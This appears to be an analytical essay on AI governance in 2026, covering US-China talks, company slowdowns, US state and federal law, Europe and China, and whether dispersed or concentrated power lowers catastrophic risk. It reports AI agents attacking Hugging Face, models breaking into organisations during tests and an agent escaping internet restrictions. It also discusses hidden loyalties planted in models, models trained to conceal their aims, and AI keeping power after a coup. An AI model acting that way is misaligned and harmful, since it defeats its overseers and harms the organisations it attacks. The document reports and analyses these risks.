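Such bargaining had a precedent in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Contact became much more frequent in 2026. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, which Zhang (2026) described as candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*. Days later Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

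Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the American and Chinese governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

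Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres outside China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May, Chinese buyers had received approval for nearly 880,000 American chips but none had shipped. Trump and Xi still met on 19 November as planned. They held hands and briefly hugged, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

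The day after the meeting, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The second standard is much weaker, since an army could meet it while still letting AI pick out targets in drone footage without human involvement, which the first would rule out.

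It is also unclear how firmly China accepts either. The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control, but no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

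Checking would be difficult even with goodwill. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 targets an hour and an officer must approve each one. The officer takes part in every decision but has only 36 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An inspector who saw only the approval records could not tell whether the officer had exercised any judgement.

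Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when they would also need to decide on tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. Linking trade and AI could give either side more to offer in return for safeguards. But a quarrel over tariffs could then interrupt talks about AI accidents, much as arms sales to Taiwan ended the two countries' nuclear talks after a single meeting.

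### Companies as actors

AI developers can slow down without a treaty, but as in the race model, a developer that pauses alone may lose its lead. Anthropic acknowledged this in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

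In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for slower development in three steps. Companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them and then coordinate on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed itself to the first step. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should control its pace and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", which endorsed the argument without promising any action.

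OpenAI matched the commitment that is easiest for a company to make alone. An evaluator costs money and may find embarrassing faults, but the company can keep training its models. A company that slows down loses far more if its rivals don't follow. American competition law may also be an obstacle to a joint slowdown, because courts can treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal. Evaluators could still make a later agreement easier. If they can confirm that a company has paused, its rivals have less reason to fear being cheated.

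A few days after the essay, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. He objected to coordination, which a company that already delays its own dangerous models may see no need for. But a company's own delay protects the public only if others hold back similar models.

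Meta's leaders have differed in tone. In November Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. VOA reports that he urged researchers to depart from the "default path", though this too is not a commitment to slow down.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment. The signatories include most leading American developers but no Chinese ones, and the accord doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI.

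Several companies did slow down in 2026. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, after its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got past its internet restrictions.

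These companies cited their own accidents or safety worries, and none clearly slowed because another had. The release dates are also evidence against that kind of response. Anthropic launched a new leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon within a week of OpenAI's September pause. A company may have privately delayed something because a rival did, and outsiders would not know. But the public record fits a simpler explanation, that companies with similar systems had similar accidents at about the same time.

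### Federal and state law in the United States

Most American AI rules come from the states. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the technology trade group CCIA cited in Broadband Breakfast. A California law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027. Every leading developer wants to do business in these states, so the states' rules can influence what happens elsewhere. In this case, the spread of power to more governments has produced safeguards that Congress had not enacted.

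Technology companies want a federal law that would override, or pre-empt, many of these rules. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting requirements are hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers tried again in November to pre-empt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

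Trump then turned to measures that didn't need Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" rules ineligible for certain broadband funds. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado weakened its law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI.

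The dispute divides each party. Colorado's Democratic governor signed that state's weaker law, while Connecticut's Democratic governor ignored CCIA's request to veto a broad new AI law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and opposes broad pre-emption. The bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress in November to leave states their authority over consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. The governors accepted that the federal government should handle national and international risks, which would include most catastrophic ones.

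The AI industry is also divided in its campaign spending. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Both groups work with Republicans and Democrats, so the division is largely within the industry rather than between the parties.

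For a time, the parties looked close to a compromise. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a national framework that would pre-empt some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding their own duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

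Then the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would stay in force. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The Democrats will soon have a large majority in the House, so she has less need of a Republican partner there.

She would still need Republican votes later. The Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they are four votes short of overcoming a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, or up to 31 and 11 more than they have. The election moved Congress towards stricter rules, but Trump, the veto player most opposed to them, remains in office.

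The election also gave politicians a stronger motive to act. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Data centres raise concerns about electricity bills and land as well as safety, so the poll doesn't measure how many voters feared a catastrophe. Democrats also disagree on how far to go. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, much stronger measures than those in Trahan's bill.

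The two parties agree more readily about China. After allegations of Chinese spying around Nvidia, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. China calls the allegations groundless. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. If it became law, a president would have to go back to Congress before offering China access to those chips in return for limits on AI, so the parties' unity on China would have made an international agreement harder to reach.

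### Europe and China

The European Union has the most comprehensive AI law but has postponed much of it. Duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and policing, were due to begin in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July moved them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Officials argued that technical standards weren't ready, and companies had complained that the rules would hold Europe back. Competition may have contributed to the delay, but both concerns could have led to it without hostility towards anyone.

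The postponement has little direct effect on catastrophic risk, because separate duties on the developers of the largest general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. These duties apply to American companies that sell in Europe, even though Europe has few leading developers of its own. An actor can therefore influence the most advanced AI without being able to build it, if it controls a market where developers want to sell.

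China has no opposition party that can reverse its rules after an election, and the absence of domestic polarisation has made its AI regulation faster. It has regulated in narrow steps, introducing compulsory labels for AI-generated content in September 2025 and rules for services that imitate human companions in July 2026. A government with this much control could probably stop a Chinese company from publishing dangerous model weights. But catastrophic risk is not the main purpose of its rules so far, most of which deal with what users see and how services treat them.

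### Rivalry and shared fear

There are two plausible ways to read these events. In the first, rivalry is the main obstacle. The United States restricts chips to stay ahead, China builds its own and gives models away, and neither can accept a general pause. A pause that froze present capabilities would preserve the American lead, so China could refuse it for the same reason it refuses nuclear limits. If China used the pause to catch up, the United States would regret agreeing to it. Rivalry would remain an obstacle even if there were only two companies, one in each country.

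On the second reading, accidents are creating a common interest. The September agreement on an alert channel followed a summer in which American models broke into several organisations. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen members of the US House, from both parties, have formed a group that plans to respond to AI failures. The Cold War precedent is somewhat encouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, while both were still building more weapons. But they did not agree on their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons until 1972, and a similar delay would be far longer than the lag between closed and open AI models.

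The two readings are compatible, because fear of accidents and fear of a rival can lead to different policies in the same government. Bessent supports warnings about incidents and human control of weapons. He also told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Everything the two governments have agreed so far lets both continue to compete. Using the alert channel will be harder for a government that has had a serious accident of its own, since an honest warning could reveal what its developers were building and how they lost control of it.

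## The case that dispersed power lowers risk

Defenders of dispersed power argue that a single world authority would have nobody outside it to notice its mistakes, or to resist it if it turned on its own people. In their view, several powers could provide these checks without being wise or friendly, as long as they don't all fail in the same way at the same time. A single authority would have no rival to warn, though, so it wouldn't need an alert channel like one between Washington and Beijing.

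### Independent mistakes

Suppose a government facing a new danger has a 20 per cent chance of picking the wrong policy. If one authority decides for everyone, the whole world runs that same risk. If five governments decide independently, the chance that all of them get it wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent.

Dispersed power helps when one good policy is enough. A country that finds a treatment or a safer way to run a laboratory can share it with the others. But dispersed power raises the risk when a single bad act, such as releasing an engineered virus, is enough to cause the harm. This is the unilateralist's curse. The chance that at least one of the five makes the mistake is 67 per cent, more than three times the chance for a single authority.

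Soviet biology is an example of this benefit. In 1948 the Soviet leadership effectively banned genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who believed that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings. The ban lasted until the mid-1960s. Biologists elsewhere continued to study genetics and worked out the structure of DNA, so Soviet scientists could draw on that research once the ban ended. If Moscow had governed the world, the error could have lasted much longer. But China and several Eastern European countries adopted Lysenko's ideas under Soviet influence, so not every government made an independent judgement.

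Even a moderate amount of copying removes most of the benefit. If half of each government's 20 per cent risk comes from a mistake that all five make together, the chance that all of them fail is about 10 per cent, some 300 times higher than with full independence. Governments do share errors. Almost every country allowed lead in petrol for decades, and the last, Algeria, stopped selling it for cars only in 2021. The number of great powers is therefore a poor guide to this kind of safety, which depends on whether those powers use different evidence, advisers and suppliers.

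### Concentrated power as the catastrophe

A world authority could also cause a disaster deliberately, if its rulers cared only about staying in power. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable, because its subjects would see no better life elsewhere and it could stagnate without falling behind a rival. East Germany, by contrast, had free neighbours, and more than two and a half million people left for the West between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. The wall then stood for 28 years, however, so free neighbours put pressure on a tyranny but do not reliably end it.

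Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of an established democracy. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament. Robots and AI systems that obeyed one leader would remove this check.

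Two routes are less visible. The head of an AI company could order its systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on until systems with that loyalty reached the army. Or a few people could keep the best tools for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

Davidson and colleagues think a single AI project would make all of this easier. Nobody outside it would have the expertise to check its systems, and the government and army would depend on it alone, so any hidden loyalty in those systems could spread to everything they used. Several comparable projects could monitor one another, and competition for customers would give each a reason to share its best systems. Davidson and colleagues therefore want armed forces to buy AI from more than one supplier, and oppose centralising development unless other risks make it necessary.

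They accept that a single project could ease the race between developers, spend more on safety and guard its models better against theft. They also accept that sharing can go too far, because a tool that protects a parliament from its president may also help a terrorist. They therefore argue that access should depend on the tool. Systems that give strategic advice should usually be widely available, while hacking tools should go first to the people who defend critical systems. Research on new weapons should stay secret from the public but not from the several government bodies that oversee it.

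More projects also mean more people who could attempt a coup. If each project has a 2 per cent chance of being led by someone who would try, five projects raise the chance of at least one attempt to almost 10 per cent. Dispersal then lowers the risk only if it cuts each attempt's chance of success to less than about a fifth of what it would be with a single project. Davidson and colleagues give good reasons to expect rival projects to make a coup harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

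Dispersal may not last, either. Davidson forecasts a 40 per cent chance of a sudden jump in progress once AI can do all AI research. In that case, better software alone would bring as much progress in the first four months as three recent years did. Even a four-month lead, about the gap between closed and open models in early 2026, could then leave one project far ahead of everyone else.

No coup of this kind has happened, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. One commenter in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* also warns that the plotters, whom most people would oppose, would have to trust AI systems to seize power with little human supervision. That would make it easier for systems with other aims to keep the power.

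### Rivalry that pays for protection

Rivals can make the world safer while trying to beat each other. Danny Quah, an economist at the National University of Singapore, calls this "inadvertent cooperation". *Multilateralism Can Survive the Loss of Consensus* (Quah, 2025) gives the race for COVID-19 vaccines as one example. In another, a government thinks a rival's subsidies for electric cars are unfair. If it responds by subsidising its own manufacturers instead of taxing imports, the world gets more cheap, clean cars.

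*Economic Principles for A New World Order of Multipolarity and Multilateralism* (Quah, 2024) uses simple games between two great powers to show when this works. The table gives one power's payoffs in two of the games. In the first, cooperating means trading freely.

| What the countries do | Payoff in the trade game | Payoff in the gridlock game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 100 | 100 |
| Only this country cooperates | 95 | −101 |
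| Only the other country cooperates | 90 | 101 |
| Neither cooperates | −100 | −100 |

In the trade game, each country does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so the two need no treaty or trust. In the gridlock game, each always does one point better by refusing. Both therefore refuse, and each ends up with −100 when it could have had 100. Quah calls this an "epic fail". Because refusing gains a country only one point, other countries could end the deadlock by offering each great power a reward of 1.1 points for cooperating. If refusing gained it 50 points, few small states could offer a large enough reward.

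On Quah's numbers, even a government that cared only about outdoing its rival would keep trade open, because a country that closes its market ends up five points behind one that doesn't. Governments often close their markets anyway. In 2024 the United States put a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars, and the European Union added duties of up to 35 per cent. Quah reports in *Incentives not Power World Order* that by 2022 countries were imposing three times as many trade restrictions as in 2019. Chinese industrial policy has still helped make electric cars cheap, and worldwide sales passed 17 million in 2024. So rivalry has produced some of the benefit Quah describes, but he doesn't estimate how often it helps.

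The Cold War is a longer test. Armstrong and Quah (2023), in *Economics for the Global Economic Order*, point out that the United States had been protectionist since its founding. It turned towards open trade in the 1950s because its leaders saw trade as a way to counter the Soviet Union. In 1955 President Eisenhower backed a new Organization for Trade Cooperation for this reason. Congress never approved American membership and the organisation never opened, although later negotiations lowered tariffs. The United States was by far the largest economy in its bloc, so the case also fits hegemonic stability theory.

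Rivalry works best when rivals can sell or boast about the protection they develop, such as a vaccine. It offers no similar reward for restraint, such as not building a virus or not training a model. Rivalry also drives spending on weapons. Quah notes that countries that keep their research secret from one another repeat costly experiments.

### Cooperation without a centre

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage shared resources without a ruler. She called the wider pattern "polycentric" governance, in which many bodies make rules for their own areas and adjust to one another, with nobody in overall charge. Assadi retells one of her cases, the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting place and moved one spot each day, so everyone got a turn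 at the best ones. They enforced these rules themselves, which was easy because a boat in the wrong place was in someone else's way.

Ostrom considered the Alanya system fragile. She also described failures elsewhere in Turkey, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir. The fleets there were both larger and split into competing groups, so these cases don't show whether size or division caused the failures. In 2010 Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and found good support for the conditions that Ostrom linked with success, such as clear boundaries and monitoring by users. But the studies mostly concern fisheries, forests and irrigation, where neighbours can see who is cheating much more easily than anyone could detect a secret weapons laboratory.

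Climate policy provides evidence from a more global problem. In 2009 ten north-eastern American states began to cap emissions from power stations, although Congress had set no national limit. Brian Murray and Peter Maniloff estimated in 2015 that emissions there would have been 24 per cent higher without the scheme. Harrison Fell and Maniloff later found that some electricity generation had moved to nearby states outside the scheme, which cancelled part of the gain.

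In 2011, Robert Keohane and David Victor described international climate cooperation as a "regime complex", a loose set of institutions between one comprehensive treaty and complete fragmentation. UN talks, trade bodies, development banks and clubs of large emitters each deal with part of the problem, so deadlock in one need not stop the others. The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence for this. The ozone-destroying gases it phased out also warm the climate, and by 2010 it had cut warming emissions by several times as much as the Kyoto Protocol's first target required. Keohane and Victor also warned that the institutions in a regime complex can work against each other.

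Minilateral agreements have a mixed record. The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 brought together around 50 invited countries to secure or remove material that terrorists could use in a bomb. The number of countries with at least a kilogram of such material fell from 32 in 2012 to 24 in 2016, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American policy group. The United States had been helping countries to remove it since the 1990s, so the summits were not the only cause of the fall. The United States also convened the summits and did much of the work, so this was cooperation led by one country. Russia stayed away from the last summit, two years after it annexed Crimea.

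Quah's main example is an appeals system for trade disputes. The United States had blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, so 16 members set up a substitute in March 2020. Quah reports that membership has since tripled to more than 50 countries. Part of that growth seems to come from counting the European Union once in the first figure and its states separately in the second, and on a consistent count membership has roughly doubled. Membership is also a weak measure of results, and arbitrators had decided only two appeals under the system by mid-2025. Quah acknowledges that small groups can deepen divisions, and cites the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad.

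The 1997 treaty against landmines shows what smaller states can achieve against the wishes of larger ones. Canada, other small and middle-sized countries and humanitarian organisations began the process, and over 150 countries joined. The United States, Russia and China did not, but Quah notes that Barack Obama accepted most of the terms in 2014. Donald Trump reversed this in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. Recorded casualties from mines and similar explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, then rose above 6,000 in 2024 as wars spread. The treaty had functioned with a very large membership for a quarter of a century, but in 2025 fear of Russia led Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states to give notice that they would leave.

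Quah (2025), in *Inadvertent Cooperation in a G-minus World*, writes that states outside the great-power rivalry can align with a side, acquiesce in what the great powers do, or try to limit the damage. He thinks the best choice depends on how much small states can change, which usefully limits his argument. They could ban their own landmines, for example, but they can't remove American or Russian warheads.

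### The argument for a single authority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped formulate the unilateralist's curse, has made the best-known case for more central control. In 2006 he used the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an AI system or even a universal moral code that could be effectively enforced. A singleton could stop arms races and prevent anyone from gaining by cutting corners on safety. Bostrom accepted that a bad one might be very hard to remove.

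In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has not yet drawn a "black ball", a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, but the urn may contain one. Nuclear bombs, for example, would have been a black ball if they could be made from common materials instead of hard-to-obtain uranium or plutonium. If 1,000 groups could build one, and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of using it in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be 63 per cent a year. Bostrom argued that if a black ball were drawn, only extremely effective policing in every country and a way to make governments cooperate would keep civilisation safe. He admitted that both could make tyranny more likely, and he didn't claim to know that a black ball exists.

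Assadi describes the danger of an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. This could happen without a tyrant or an attack. The spread of farming is the historical example. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. In the future, competition between digital minds might favour those that work hardest. In an extreme case Assadi takes from Bostrom, such minds might even stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete.

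Assadi says three things could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or technology that favours defence so heavily that communities can safely ignore their competitors. If someone sees a 70 per cent chance of no world government, a 60 per cent chance that coordination is then too weak, and a 50 per cent chance that defence has no such advantage either, the chance that all three are missing is 21 per cent. An evolutionary future is at least that likely if competition would inevitably take over in that case and humanity doesn't go extinct first. Assadi leaves open how bad that future would be. Competition doesn't determine everything today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and could make them more competitive.

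Defenders of dispersed power have a good reply to Assadi, because one of the three remedies is coordination without a world government, which Assadi thinks may be the more promising one. They can also argue that a singleton gets only one attempt. If a world government had a one-in-ten chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, it would have to lower the chance of equally bad disasters by more than ten percentage points to be worth the risk, and nobody can estimate either number with confidence.

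Their reply to the vulnerable-world argument is weaker. Five governments that each control their own laboratories are far less dangerous than 1,000 groups with the means to make a bomb, so one can favour dispersing power among states but oppose dispersing it among individuals. In 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously required every country to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other private groups. Each country enforces this on its own territory, with no world police. But if the black ball ever came, safety would depend on the country with the weakest enforcement, and when power is dispersed there is no good way to deal with a government that can't or won't act.

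### Disagreement and hostility

These arguments are about the number of decision-makers and don't show that polarisation is also useful. Polarisation might help if people who disagree expose one another's errors. In 2019 Feng Shi and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles were better when their editors included a balanced mix of left and right than when they leaned one way. The effect was strongest for political articles but also appeared in those on social issues and science. The mixed groups argued at greater length and stayed more focused on the content.

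The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act on their own judgement against the majority. It cites Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who made colleagues wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Both are hand-picked successes, and the post doesn't count the dissenters who did harm. A commenter suggests a sensible compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," in which people would form their own views of a danger, then combine them before anyone does something irreversible.

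Hostility can cancel the gain by making people vote with their camp. If five officials each judge independently, are right 80 per cent of the time and decide by majority, the group is wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. If three of them always follow a party leader who is also right 80 per cent of the time, the group is wrong 20 per cent of the time, as often as a single official.

Research on teams supports the same conclusion. In 2012, Frank de Wit and colleagues combined 116 studies of conflict within groups. On average, disagreement about the task had little relation to performance. The relation was more favourable where such disagreement was only weakly linked to personal conflict, and where researchers measured the quality of decisions. Wikipedia has some of these advantages, since its editors work under common rules and risk only having a paragraph changed if they lose an argument.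 By contrast, a government that admits a rival is right about a laboratory leak may have to accept blame for the deaths.
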